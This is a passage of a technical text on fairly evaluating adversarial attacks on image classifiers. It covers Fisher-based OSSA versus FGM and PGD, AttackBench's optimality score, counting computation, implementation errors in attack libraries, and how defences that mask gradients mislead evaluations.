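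How researchers count failed attacks can matter more than the difference they report. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues report a fooling rate of 95.21% and a mean smallest norm of 1.11 for FGM, and 97.85% and 1.06 for OSSA. They don't explain how they count failures in the mean. If they left failures out, OSSA's mean covers more images, probably harder ones, and so understates its advantage. If they instead counted each failure as 6.0, the upper limit of a related search in the same paper, failures would account for 0.29 of FGM's mean and 0.13 of OSSA's, and the means over successes alone would be 0.86 for FGM and 0.95 for OSSA. The published gap of 0.05 is compatible with either way of counting.

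The median is less fragile. If failures count as infinite, the median is the budget at which the success rate reaches 50%, and it stays finite as long as the attack breaks more than half of the images. In the example with ten images, it is 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B, correctly ranking B as stronger. However, it does not depend on the size of the distances on the harder half of the images, where a new attack may be most useful. Counting clean errors as zero also lowers the median. If the model misclassifies 20% of the clean images, the median over all images is only the 37.5th percentile of the correctly classified ones.

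Other percentiles give more information about hard images. Zhao and colleagues report that OSSA reaches a 90% fooling rate at norms of 2.1 on MNIST, 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on ImageNet, compared with mean norms of 1.80, 1.06 and 0.47.

A perturbation's size in one norm does not determine its size in another. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74. An ℓ∞ budget guarantees an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5 only if the budget is 2.3/255 or less. Conversely, an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 guarantees only that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5, half of the full range.

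The ℓ2 norms of perturbations are hard to compare across image sizes. A norm of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 2.3/255. The same norm spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image changes each value by only 0.3/255. An average of norms over datasets with different image sizes therefore has no clear meaning.

### The curve and the area under it

The security evaluation curve shows every budget at once. It plots robust accuracy, $\rho_a(\varepsilon) = 1 - \mathrm{ASR}_a(\varepsilon)$, where the success rate counts all inputs. The curve starts at clean accuracy when the budget is zero and falls as the budget grows. A lower curve means a stronger attack. The journey from P's lead at 0.4 to Q's lead at 0.8 appears on the plot as two curves that cross. (In the conference version of the AttackBench paper, Cinà and colleagues call this the robustness evaluation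 curve.)

To get a single number, an evaluator can take the area under the curve up to some budget $\varepsilon_0$. Each image adds $1/N$ to the height of the curve until the budget reaches its distance, so the area is

$$\mathrm{AUSEC}_a(\varepsilon_0) = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min\bigl(d_a(x),\, \varepsilon_0\bigr)$$

This is a mean distance in which clean errors count as zero and failures count as $\varepsilon_0$. Unlike a mean over successes alone, it cannot be lower for an attack that does worse on every image.

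The area still depends on the maximum budget chosen. Up to a budget of 1.2, the areas for attacks P and Q are 0.70 and 0.58, so Q is stronger, but up to 0.5 they are 0.40 and 0.50, so P is stronger. When curves cross, the evaluator should show them and say which range of budgets matters for the application.

Areas under the accuracy curve are not comparable across models either. Suppose one model classifies every image correctly, and an attack needs norm 0.5 for each image. Another model classifies half of the images correctly, and the attack needs norm 1.0 for each of those. The area is 0.5 for both, although the attack needs twice the norm on the second model.

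### AttackBench's optimality score

Cinà and colleagues designed their score to remove this dependence on clean accuracy and to measure how far an attack is from the best known result. They first define a hypothetical best attack, whose distance for each image is the best-known distance $d_*(x)$. They then set $\varepsilon_0$ to the largest of these distances, which is the budget at which the best attack's curve reaches zero.

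If an attack breaks nothing within $\varepsilon_0$, its curve stays at the clean accuracy $\rho$, and the area under it is a rectangle of size $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$. A working attack removes part of this rectangle. Local optimality is the area that the attack removes divided by the area that the best attack removes:

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \mathrm{AUSEC}_a(\varepsilon_0)}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \mathrm{AUSEC}_*(\varepsilon_0)}$$

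The paper's formula has $\rho(\varepsilon_0)$ where it should have clean accuracy, $\rho(0)$. The text makes the intended meaning clear, but implementing the formula as printed gives the wrong score.

Replacing each area with its sum over images gives a simpler form. Clean errors drop out, and so does the factor $1/N$. If $C$ is the set of images that the model classifies correctly, then

$$\xi_a = \frac{\sum_{x\in C} \max\bigl(\varepsilon_0 - d_a(x),\,0\bigr)}{\sum_{x\in C} \bigl(\varepsilon_0 - d_*(x)\bigr)}$$

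Suppose there are four images, all correctly classified, with best-known distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so that $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.8:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known distance | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | |
| The attack's distance | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | |
| Area removed by the best attack | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Area removed by this attack | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

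The score is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. The attack gets no credit on image 3 because a distance of 0.9 exceeds $\varepsilon_0$. A score of 1 means the attack matched the best-known distance on every image.

Global optimality is the average of the local scores over all the models in the benchmark, and AttackBench ranks attacks by it.

The optimality score can distinguish attacks that have the same success rate. On a CIFAR-10 network whose defence obscures its gradients, one version of *DeepFool* and one of APGD both broke 100% of the images under the ℓ2 norm when the budget was unlimited, but their optimality scores were 0.9% and 95.8% respectively. *DeepFool* scored low because its perturbations were very large. Cinà and colleagues report success at unlimited budgets mainly as a check on the code, since an attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed.

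### Limits of the optimality score

In the simpler formula, image $x$ has a weight of $\varepsilon_0 - d_*(x)$, so images do not count equally. In the example, image 1 counts three times as much as image 3, and image 4 does not count at all. The attack could fail completely on image 4 and still score 0.75. A Fisher attack whose main advantage was breaking the most robust images would score only slightly higher for it.

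A single very robust image can also hide differences between attacks. If image 4 had a best-known distance of 8.0 and the attack matched it, $\varepsilon_0$ would be 8.0. The sums would become 22.4 and 22.8, and the score would rise from 0.75 to 0.98 even though the attack did no better on the first three images. The score also can't be computed if no attack has ever found an adversarial example for some image, because $\varepsilon_0$ is then infinite. A benchmark can solve both problems by fixing $\varepsilon_0$ in advance at the largest budget of interest and capping all distances, including best-known ones, at that value.

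"Optimality" in the name refers to the best result so far, so an attack can score 1 without being close to the true minimum. When a new attack finds smaller perturbations, Cinà and colleagues recompute every score from stored results without running the old attacks again. The scores can move in either direction:

- If a new attack breaks image 1 at 0.1, the best attack's sum rises to 1.3 and the old attack's score falls from 0.75 to 0.69.
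- If a new attack instead breaks image 4 at 0.6, $\varepsilon_0$ falls to 0.6. The sums become 0.5 and 0.6, and the old attack's score rises to 0.83.

Adding an attack can even reverse the order of two others in the global ranking. Suppose attack A has local scores of 0.90 and 0.50 on two models, and attack B has 0.60 and 0.78, so their averages are 0.70 and 0.69. Attack C is then added. It finds smaller perturbations on the first model and raises the best attack's sum there by half, without changing $\varepsilon_0$. The scores of A and B on that model fall to 0.60 and 0.40, which changes their averages to 0.55 and 0.59 and puts B ahead. Any published score should therefore come with a list of the attacks used to compute it.

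The global score depends just as much on the list of models. The original version of FAB has ℓ2 scores between 84.1% and 96.8% on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks, but 1.4% on the fifth, which obscures its gradients. Its average is 74.5% with that network and 92.8% without it. The local scores are more useful for judging how an attack behaves on ordinary networks.

Some of the published scores do not seem to follow from the formula. The APGD version that computed no gradients has an ℓ2 optimality of 66.2% on the undefended network, although it succeeded on only 5.2% of the images. Even if it had broken those images at distance zero, the formula could give 66.2% only if the best-known distances for the other images averaged more than 90% of the largest one. It seems more likely that the software handles failures differently from how the paper describes. Benchmark designers who adopt the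 score should compute it from the individual distances and check that an attack that does nothing scores zero.

### Scoring by divergence or confidence

An evaluator could also compare attacks by how much they change the model's predicted probabilities. This would favour OSSA, because the Fisher direction maximises KL divergence to second order for small ℓ2 perturbations. Scoring by the rise in cross-entropy would instead favour FGM, which maximises that rise to first order.

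In case B, the linear model on which FGM beat OSSA, the two measures disagree. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, the results are:

| Attack | KL divergence from the clean prediction | Probability of the correct class | Highest wrong probability | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSSA | 0.184 | 0.438 | 0.288 | No |
| FGM | 0.040 | 0.439 | 0.457 | Yes |

OSSA changes the prediction more than four times as much as FGM by this measure, but only FGM fools the model.

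Wei and colleagues make the best case for looking beyond the predicted class. They argue that an attack that raises the loss but leaves the order of the class probabilities intact does not really test the model. Changes in probability can also do harm without changing the predicted class. For example, a medical system might send an image to a doctor whenever the model's confidence is below 0.8. An attacker who lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.60 on thousands of images could overwhelm the doctors. Unlike a success rate, divergence also gives some information about images that no attack has broken.

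These are good reasons to measure changes in probability, but KL divergence is a poor measure of the harm. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.60. The divergence is 1.18 if a perturbation raises this probability to 0.99, but only 0.08 if it lowers it to 0.40 and causes an error. The perturbation that makes the model more certain of the right answer scores more than 14 times as high. For the medical system, the evaluator should instead count how many images the attack pushes below 0.8.

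Confidence alone is also an ambiguous measure of strength. Wei and colleagues plot the largest class probability for clean images and for images perturbed by the Carlini–Wagner attack and by their Fisher method. Confidence drops sharply for the Fisher images but stays high for many of the Carlini–Wagner images, which they take as confirmation of "pseudo-attacks", meaning attacks that leave the predicted class unchanged. But the plot shows only the confidence in whichever class the model predicts, not whether that class has changed. An image with high confidence may be a failed attack or a confident error, and one with low confidence may still be classified correctly.

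If a benchmark is meant to measure changes in probability, the right baseline is again PGD maximizing the divergence. Beating FGM on divergence shows little more than that the two attacks have different objectives.

### Marginal contribution

None of these measures shows whether a new attack finds failures that the existing ones miss. Its marginal contribution does. Let $d_*(x)$ now be the best-known distance before anyone runs the new attack $b$. At budget $\varepsilon$, the marginal contribution is the share of inputs that only $b$ breaks:

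$$M_b(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{x : d_b(x) \le \varepsilon < d_*(x)\}$$

This is exactly how far the ensemble's robust accuracy falls when $b$ joins it. Inputs that the model already gets wrong have a best-known distance of zero and never count. Adding up the contribution over all budgets gives the average fall in the best-known distance:

$$\int_0^\infty M_b(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max\bigl(d_*(x) - d_b(x),\, 0\bigr)$$

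The result can be very different from the optimality score. Suppose that two attacks, F and R, join the benchmark with the four images from the earlier example:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Optimality | Average fall in best-known distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known so far | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | | |
| Attack F | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.075 |
| Attack R | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0 |

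Attack R has a much better optimality score than attack F but finds no new adversarial examples. F is worse on three of the four images, but it lowers the ensemble's robust accuracy from 50% to 25% at a budget of 0.5.

An attack's marginal contribution depends on which attacks the evaluator has already run. If two new attacks succeed on the same additional images, the one run second appears to add nothing. The evaluator should therefore run the strongest available gradient attacks first.

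Almost any extra attempt breaks a few more images, even another run of PGD from a new random start. The evaluator should therefore compare what the Fisher attack adds with what the existing attacks would add with the same number of extra passes. Suppose a Fisher attack breaks 12 new images out of 1,000, and extra PGD runs with the same number of passes break 10. Then most of the apparent benefit comes from trying again, and the evaluator would need a significance test before crediting the other two images to the Fisher matrix.

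## Equal computation and sound implementations

Zhao and colleagues plot the error rates of their iterated attacks against the number of iterations. Each iteration of BIM takes one forward and one backward pass. On a ten-class CIFAR-10 network, an iteration of OSSA, the Fisher attack, takes one forward and ten backward passes if it uses every class gradient. At equal iteration counts, OSSA therefore gets five and a half times as many passes as BIM. A fair comparison gives both attacks the same amount of computation and uses a correct implementation of each. An error in either can change the results more than the choice between the Fisher direction and the gradient does.

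### Passes per direction

A PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass regardless of the number of classes, because the loss is a single number. The exact Fisher matrix needs a separate gradient for each class, so computing a Fisher direction with $K$ classes takes one forward and $K$ backward passes. AttackBench limits attacks to 2,000 passes, which is enough for 1,000 PGD steps. Within the same limit, an exact Fisher attack can compute 181 directions with ten classes, but only one with 1,000 classes.

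The class gradients, weighted by the class probabilities, sum to zero, so the attacker can calculate one from the rest and save a backward pass. This raises the number of directions the attacker can compute from 181 to 200 at the larger budget, and from one to two at the smaller. OSSA's own sign check takes one more forward pass and reduces 181 directions to 166, while trying both signs takes two more and reduces them to 153.

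With its sign check, OSSA takes 12 passes on CIFAR-10, as many as six PGD steps, so a comparison at equal computation is with six-step PGD rather than FGM. The relative difference between OSSA and FGM is smaller when the evaluator searches for the shortest successful perturbation, because neither attack's direction depends on the budget and each trial length takes only one forward pass. With 20 trial lengths, FGM takes 22 passes and OSSA takes 32. With 1,000 classes and the same 20 trial lengths, however, OSSA takes 1,022.

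### Avoiding the separate class gradients

Power iteration needs only the product $G\eta$, and the attacker can compute this without any separate class gradients. The Fisher matrix factors as $G = J^\top G_z J$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output probabilities with respect to the input and $G_z$ is diagonal with entries $1/p_k$. The attacker multiplies from right to left:

1. Compute $J\eta$, the rate at which each of the $K$ probabilities changes along $\eta$. Forward-mode differentiation does this by carrying $\eta$ through the network layer by layer, which takes about as much work as a forward pass.
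2. Divide each of the $K$ results by its $p_k$, which takes almost no time.
3. Multiply by $J^\top$ in one backward pass.

The attacker can avoid dividing by tiny probabilities by using the derivatives of the logits in place of $J$ and $\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf p) - \mathbf p\mathbf p^\top$ in place of $G_z$. Either way, a round of power iteration takes two passes for any number of classes, so ten rounds take 21 passes, including the first forward pass. The finite-difference method from virtual adversarial training takes the same number of passes but gives only an approximate product.

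| Method | Passes per direction, 10 classes | Directions in 2,000 passes | Passes per direction, 1,000 classes | Directions in 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Fisher, all class gradients | 11 | 181 | 1,001 | 1 |
| Fisher, ten rounds with Jacobian products | 21 | 95 | 21 | 95 |

For ten classes, computing the gradients separately takes less computation and gives the eigenvector exactly. For 1,000 classes, Jacobian products make an iterated Fisher attack practical, although with equal computation it still computes fewer than a tenth as many directions as PGD.

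The product $J\eta$ should count as one forward pass if the software reuses the stored results of an earlier pass, and as two if it runs the network again. Software without forward-mode differentiation can compute $J\eta$ with two backward passes, both of which should count. Copying the image $K$ times and computing all the class gradients in a single call still takes as much work as $K$ forward and $K$ backward passes. An automatic counter may miss any of these, so the evaluator should test it on a case with a known count.

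Forward and backward passes also take different amounts of time. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, a PGD step takes as long as 3 forward passes and an exact ten-class Fisher direction takes as long as 21. The Fisher direction then takes 7 times as long as the PGD step, although it uses only 5.5 times as many passes. A benchmark should therefore report both the number of passes and the running times, measured on the same machine.

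### How long OSSA takes

Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of finding the eigenvector. One was the Lanczos algorithm, another iterative method that needs only products with $G$. Their mean times, in seconds, were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full eigendecomposition | 1.49 | Intractable |
| Lanczos | 0.30 | 58.63 |
| Lanczos with sampled classes | 0.15 | 7.23 |
| Power iteration | 0.28 | 47.79 |
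| Power iteration with sampled classes | 0.25 | 3.15 |

The sampled versions draw about a fifth as many classes as the dataset contains. Zhao and colleagues used sampling in their attack experiments only on ImageNet, where it made power iteration 15 times faster. Drawing a fifth as many classes would explain only a fivefold speedup. The rest may come from repeated draws of the same likely classes, whose gradients the program needs to compute only once.

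Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the times are for one image or a batch, and they give none for FGM. As a rough estimate, if the 47.79 seconds were spent on 1,000 class gradients, each took about 0.05 seconds, and about 66 could be computed in the sampled version's 3.15 seconds. If forward and backward passes take equally long, that is enough time for roughly 33 steps of PGD. If the program recomputed the gradients in every round, each one took less time and the equivalent number of PGD steps is higher. FGM therefore needs much less computation than sampled OSSA on ImageNet, where the two had almost the same mean perturbation norm.

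As written, the OSSA algorithm draws new classes in every round of power iteration, so an evaluator counting passes should include every gradient the program computes, not just the 200 or so draws in a single round.

### AttackBench's rules

Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench because papers on new attacks had used different models, code and amounts of computation. They tested 102 implementations from six public libraries and from the original developers, counting an implementation separately for each norm. None of the attacks uses the Fisher matrix. They report 815 runs, but the counts they list, 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, add up to 650.

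Of the five CIFAR-10 networks, one is undefended, one has a certified defence, one has a defence that obscures its gradients, and two were trained on adversarial examples in different ways. The four ImageNet networks are an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained models. Each attack ran on all the CIFAR-10 test images or on 5,000 ImageNet validation images.

A wrapper around the model counts the forward and backward passes for each image. After 2,000 passes, it returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can continue without crashing but makes no further progress. The wrapper also records the best adversarial perturbation the attack has tried, because some implementations return the last one even if an earlier one was better.

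Fixed-budget attacks need an extra search to find a minimum distance. For the ℓ2 norm, the search starts at a budget of 1, doubles it after a failure and halves it after a success. Once one budget has failed and another has worked, it uses binary search between them. Cinà and colleagues describe ten budgets in total, which leaves PGD about 100 steps at each.

The search reruns the whole attack at every budget. This hardly matters for FGM, which used 41 forward and 20 backward passes on average even though it needed only one gradient. But an exact OSSA on ImageNet would use 1,001 passes on the first budget and run out of passes during the second. Anyone adding OSSA to AttackBench should therefore submit it as a minimum-norm attack that computes the direction once and searches over its length. This leaves 999 forward passes for checking the sign and trying different lengths.

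### What the ranking shows about FGM

On CIFAR-10, the leading ℓ2 attacks and FGM had these averages over the five networks (PDGD is a primal-dual gradient attack):

| Attack | Success at unlimited budget | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 100% | 92.9 | 998 | 998 |
| APGD | 100% | 92.9 | 775 | 755 |
| Targeted APGD | 100% | 92.2 | 522 | 482 |
| PDGD | 99% | 91.7 | 994 | 994 |
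| FMN | 99.5% | 90.8 | 998 | 998 |
| FGM | 97.6% | 37.9 | 41 | 20 |

Optimality measures how closely an attack's perturbation sizes match the smallest known ones, with a maximum of 100. FGM almost always succeeds if it can change the image without limit, but its perturbations are much larger than the smallest known. A Fisher attack could therefore beat FGM by a wide margin and still be much weaker than DDN.

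However, the comparison does not give FGM and DDN equal computation, because FGM used only 61 of the 2,000 passes allowed. Some of DDN's advantage surely comes from taking more steps. To judge a 12-pass Fisher attack, an evaluator would also need DDN's and PGD's results after 12 passes, which the ranking does not include.

Cinà and colleagues promised a continuously updated leaderboard in the conference version of the AttackBench paper, published in April 2025. The ensemble method that Scionis and colleagues published in 2026 goes further by directly measuring the benefit of extra passes.

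### The same attack in different libraries

AttackBench found larger differences between implementations of one attack than between many different attacks:

| Attack | Dataset and norm | Stronger implementation | Weaker implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.9 (original) | 25.6 (ART) |
| APGD | ImageNet, ℓ2 | 95.9 (AdvLib) | 36.2 (original) |
| APGD | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 97.0 (AdvLib) | 39.1 (original) |
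| BIM | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 88.3 (Foolbox) | 22.6 (ART) |

ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and AdvLib and Foolbox are two other public libraries. The Foolbox score is an average calculated from its published scores on the five networks.

Cinà and colleagues attribute the ℓ1 gap to APGD's default number of random starts, which is five in ART and one in the original code. The extra starts use up the passes at large budgets before the search can reach smaller ones. On ImageNet, they point out that the original code maximises cross-entropy while AdvLib uses the DLR loss. The difference in loss may not explain the whole gap, since the two implementations are only about two points apart under the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10.

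ART's version of BIM scores lower than FGM, which takes only one step and cannot correct it. An evaluator who used ART's BIM as the iterated baseline would conclude that extra gradient steps weaken an attack. If an iterated attack scores lower than its one-step version, the evaluator should check the code and settings for errors before comparing it with anything else.

Some implementation faults waste computation without giving a wrong answer. Certain versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack differentiate two logits separately and then subtract the gradients, which takes two backward passes. Subtracting the logits first would take one. Other faults stop the attack. For example, the TorchAttacks version of *DeepFool* crashes on some class labels, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN can fail when it projects a perturbation back into the budget.

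Running time also depends on the code. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the original ℓ2 APGD made 1,850 passes in 709 seconds. AdvLib's version made 1,990 in 277 seconds and scored almost the same. AdvLib is the only library tested that lets each image in a batch have its own budget, which probably explains much of the difference. If a Fisher attack takes twice as long as someone else's APGD, the difference may have little to do with computing the eigenvector.

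### The DEEPSEC critique

Implementation errors can distort a whole set of benchmark results, as *DEEPSEC* (2019) shows. It tested 16 attacks against 13 defences, and its developers wrote their own versions of many of them. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) examined four of the attacks and one of the defences and found at least one significant flaw in each.

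On MNIST, *DEEPSEC* reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. For JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels, *DEEPSEC* reported 76%, while an existing public implementation reached 95%. OSSA's largest lead over FGM in fooling rate was 2.6 percentage points, on CIFAR-10, and an error in FGM a tenth as large as *DEEPSEC*'s FGSM error could produce that lead.

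Carlini then ran *DEEPSEC*'s FGSM code 16 times. The success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Standard FGSM has no random component, so something else must have varied between runs. Drawing a new set of 1,000 images for each run would account for a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 6.8 points, the success rates of two equally strong attacks, each run once, would differ by more than 9.6 points about a third of the time.

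Running both attacks on the same trained model and the same images removes most of this variation. OSSA's results will still vary slightly because it starts from a random vector and may sample classes. An evaluator should repeat it with several random seeds and report the spread. The evaluator may also keep the best result for each image, but should then count the passes from all the runs towards OSSA's total.

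Another error came from using different images for different attacks. *DEEPSEC* reported that, against one defence, an attack that takes a single step towards the least likely class succeeded 39% of the time, and its iterated version 16.3%. Carlini found that *DEEPSEC* had calculated the first rate over only the 134 images whose perturbed versions had already fooled an undefended model, and the second over all 1,000 images. The single-step attack therefore succeeded on about 52 images, and the iterated attack on 163.

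*DEEPSEC* also reported a lower success rate at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 than at 0.2. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so it can't make an attacker who searches properly less successful. Carlini further objects that *DEEPSEC* created its perturbations on undefended models and then tested them on the defended ones. This measures whether perturbations transfer from one model to another, not how well the defences resist attacks made for them.

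His advice is to compare any re-implementation with existing code before relying on its results. For FGM, this takes minutes.

### Tuning both attacks equally

A correctly implemented baseline attack can still be weak if its settings are poor. Someone developing a new attack has usually tried many settings for it, but may run the baseline with the library's defaults.

Cinà and colleagues used default settings for every attack except Carlini–Wagner, whose usual 10,000 steps would exceed the pass limit. This avoids favouring one attack through tuning, but the ranking then depends partly on how well each library's developers chose their defaults. One option in AdvLib's DDN changed its ℓ2 score on a CIFAR-10 network from 82.4 to 98.0. The option is called "NQ", which presumably means that the attack does not round pixel values to the 256 levels of an ordinary image. Whether a new attack that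 scored 90 ranked above DDN would depend on this option.

A fairer procedure is to try the same number of settings for each attack on one set of images and test the chosen settings on another. Otherwise the more heavily tuned attack benefits from luck. Suppose ten settings are equally good and the measured success rate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring one will on average look about 1.5 points better than it is, while a baseline with only one setting will not be overestimated on average.

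One-step attacks have few settings to tune. FGM's only setting is the scale of the logits, while OSSA also has the number of rounds and the number of sampled classes. Iterated attacks have many more settings, which for PGD include the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the starting point.

A fixed step size could also put a Fisher attack at a disadvantage. Cinà and colleagues found that none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size and that nearly all normalised or projected the gradient. Iterated OSSA also normalises its direction, but Zhao and colleagues ran it with a fixed step size for each dataset. If it performs worse than APGD, the reason may be APGD's better step-size schedule. An evaluator can test this by replacing the gradient in APGD with the Fisher direction and leaving everything else unchanged.

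### Detecting a failed attack

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because something went wrong in the search. To tell these apart, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six automatic checks. The thresholds in the table are the ones they used:

| Warning sign | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| The input gradient is zero, or the program can't compute it | Approximate the part of the model that causes the problem |
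| The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the input | Average the loss over random changes to the input |
| The attack returns a failure although it found an adversarial example earlier | Return the best result, not the last |
| At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss comes in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| The perturbation fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include every part of the real model in the attack |
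| The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The third problem was present in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and TorchAttacks. Against one defence with very noisy gradients, PGD found an adversarial example for 23% of the images and then moved away from it, so the evaluation counted those images as robust.

The fourth check gave a warning for every image in the original evaluation of a defence that combines several networks. That evaluation used ten steps of PGD and reported a robust accuracy of 48%. When Pintor and colleagues increased the steps to 100, robust accuracy fell to zero. A Fisher attack compared with the ten-step version could have looked far stronger than PGD only because PGD had run for too few steps.

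As Pintor and colleagues acknowledge, the checks detect only known problems, so an attack that passes all six may still be weak. The result of the unlimited-budget check may also depend on how the evaluator runs it. APGD failed it on all ten images tested from a model trained to have low confidence on adversarial examples, but Cinà and colleagues, who searched through a series of finite budgets, later reached 100% success with APGD on a network trained by the same method.

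The eigenvector calculation in a Fisher attack can fail before the attack changes the image. If the model is very confident, $G\eta$ may round to zero, and rescaling it to length 1 then divides by zero. The program should report this as a numerical failure and not count the image as robust.

Power iteration can also stop too early. With $\lambda = \eta^\top G\eta$ for a unit vector $\eta$, the evaluator can calculate the relative error

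$$r = \frac{\|G\eta - \lambda\eta\|_2}{\lambda}$$

which is zero for an exact eigenvector. In the three-class toy model used earlier to illustrate OSSA, $r$ is 59% after one round and 5% after three. A small $r$ does not guarantee that the eigenvector is the leading one, because an unlucky start can lead to another. Repeating the calculation from a few random starts and keeping the vector with the largest $\lambda$ makes this unlikely.

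## Weak defences and defences not adapted to the new attack

If a Fisher attack breaks a defended model that PGD could not, the Fisher direction may be better than the gradient, the defence may have disabled PGD by accident, or its developers may have prepared it only for gradient attacks. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to know how the defence works and who has already tried to break it.

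### Four kinds of target

Every competent attack eventually succeeds on an undefended network, so the better attack is the one that succeeds with a smaller perturbation. This is a fair test of the Fisher direction because nobody has designed the network to resist one of the attacks. The result may not hold for defended networks, whose gradients can behave very differently.

Some defences cause gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker even though small perturbations still change the model's decisions. If a new attack outperforms PGD on such a model, this shows only that the new attack depends less on the damaged gradients. PGD often succeeds too once someone repairs them.

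Other defences leave the gradients usable, but their developers tuned them against one older attack, such as FGM. Breaking such a defence with a new attack shows that the defence is narrow. To show that the new attack is stronger, the evaluator also has to adapt the defence to it.

The most informative target is a defence that has held up under adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attacker as one who starts after the defence is final, uses full knowledge of it, and is limited only by the threat model, such as its perturbation budget. If a new attack lowers robust accuracy on such a model by even one percentage point, it has found perturbations that skilled attackers looked for and missed.

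### How a confident softmax hides the gradient

Gradient masking does not require a deliberate defence. Very large logits are enough, because they push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. With two classes and a logit gap of $m$, the loss gradient and the Fisher matrix both shrink roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$. This would do no harm in exact arithmetic, because both attacks rescale their direction to the budget. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, however, rounding causes two different failures:

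| Logit gap | Probability of the wrong class | What happens in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | Both directions are accurate |
| 20 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | The probability of the correct class rounds to 1 |
| 200 | $10^{-87}$ | The probability of the wrong class rounds to 0 as well |

At a gap of 200, the loss gradient and the Fisher matrix are both exactly zero, and neither attack has a direction to follow. The failure at a gap of 20 is harder to notice. In its original form, the cross-entropy gradient that Croce and Hein give is

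$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When $p_y$ rounds to 1, the first term becomes zero but the second remains, so code that follows this formula returns a nonzero gradient that points in the wrong direction.

Suppose a linear two-class model has logit gradients of (−20, 0) for the correct class and (0, 20) for the wrong one, and a logit gap of 20. The exact loss gradient points along (1, 1), and a step of length 0.71 in that direction reaches the boundary. The rounded gradient points along (0, 1), so FGM needs a step of length 1.00. If OSSA computes each class gradient separately, it still steps along (1, 1), because the gradient of the wrong class's log-probability is large and contains both logit gradients. The two attacks are identical on a linear two-class model in exact arithmetic, so OSSA's advantage here comes entirely from rounding. Dividing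 the logits by ten before computing the gradient, or switching to 64-bit arithmetic, removes this advantage.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a defence whose logits are the negative distances between an image's features and a fixed centre for each class. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then replaced the cross-entropy loss with the distance to a wrong class's centre and minimised it for each wrong class in turn, which brought accuracy below 0.5%. Rescaling the logits is a good first repair to an attack, but its failure to lower accuracy much does not show that a model is robust.

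### Published defences that relied on masking

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences newly accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Suitably modified attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% on six of these and to 55% on the seventh. The two defences that did not mask gradients used adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images.

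Athalye and colleagues found three causes of masking, each with its own repair:

- Some defences include a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the model as usual in the forward pass but replaces that step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.
- Some defences make random changes to the image or the network, so each gradient is partly noise. The attacker averages gradients over many random draws.
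- Others run a long optimisation before classifying, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on its way back through it. The attacker searches over a different set of variables that avoids the long computation.

Thermometer encoding is an example of the first cause. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. After the repair, accuracy fell to 30%. The same kind of adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. The developers had trained the network against an attack that the encoding weakened, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

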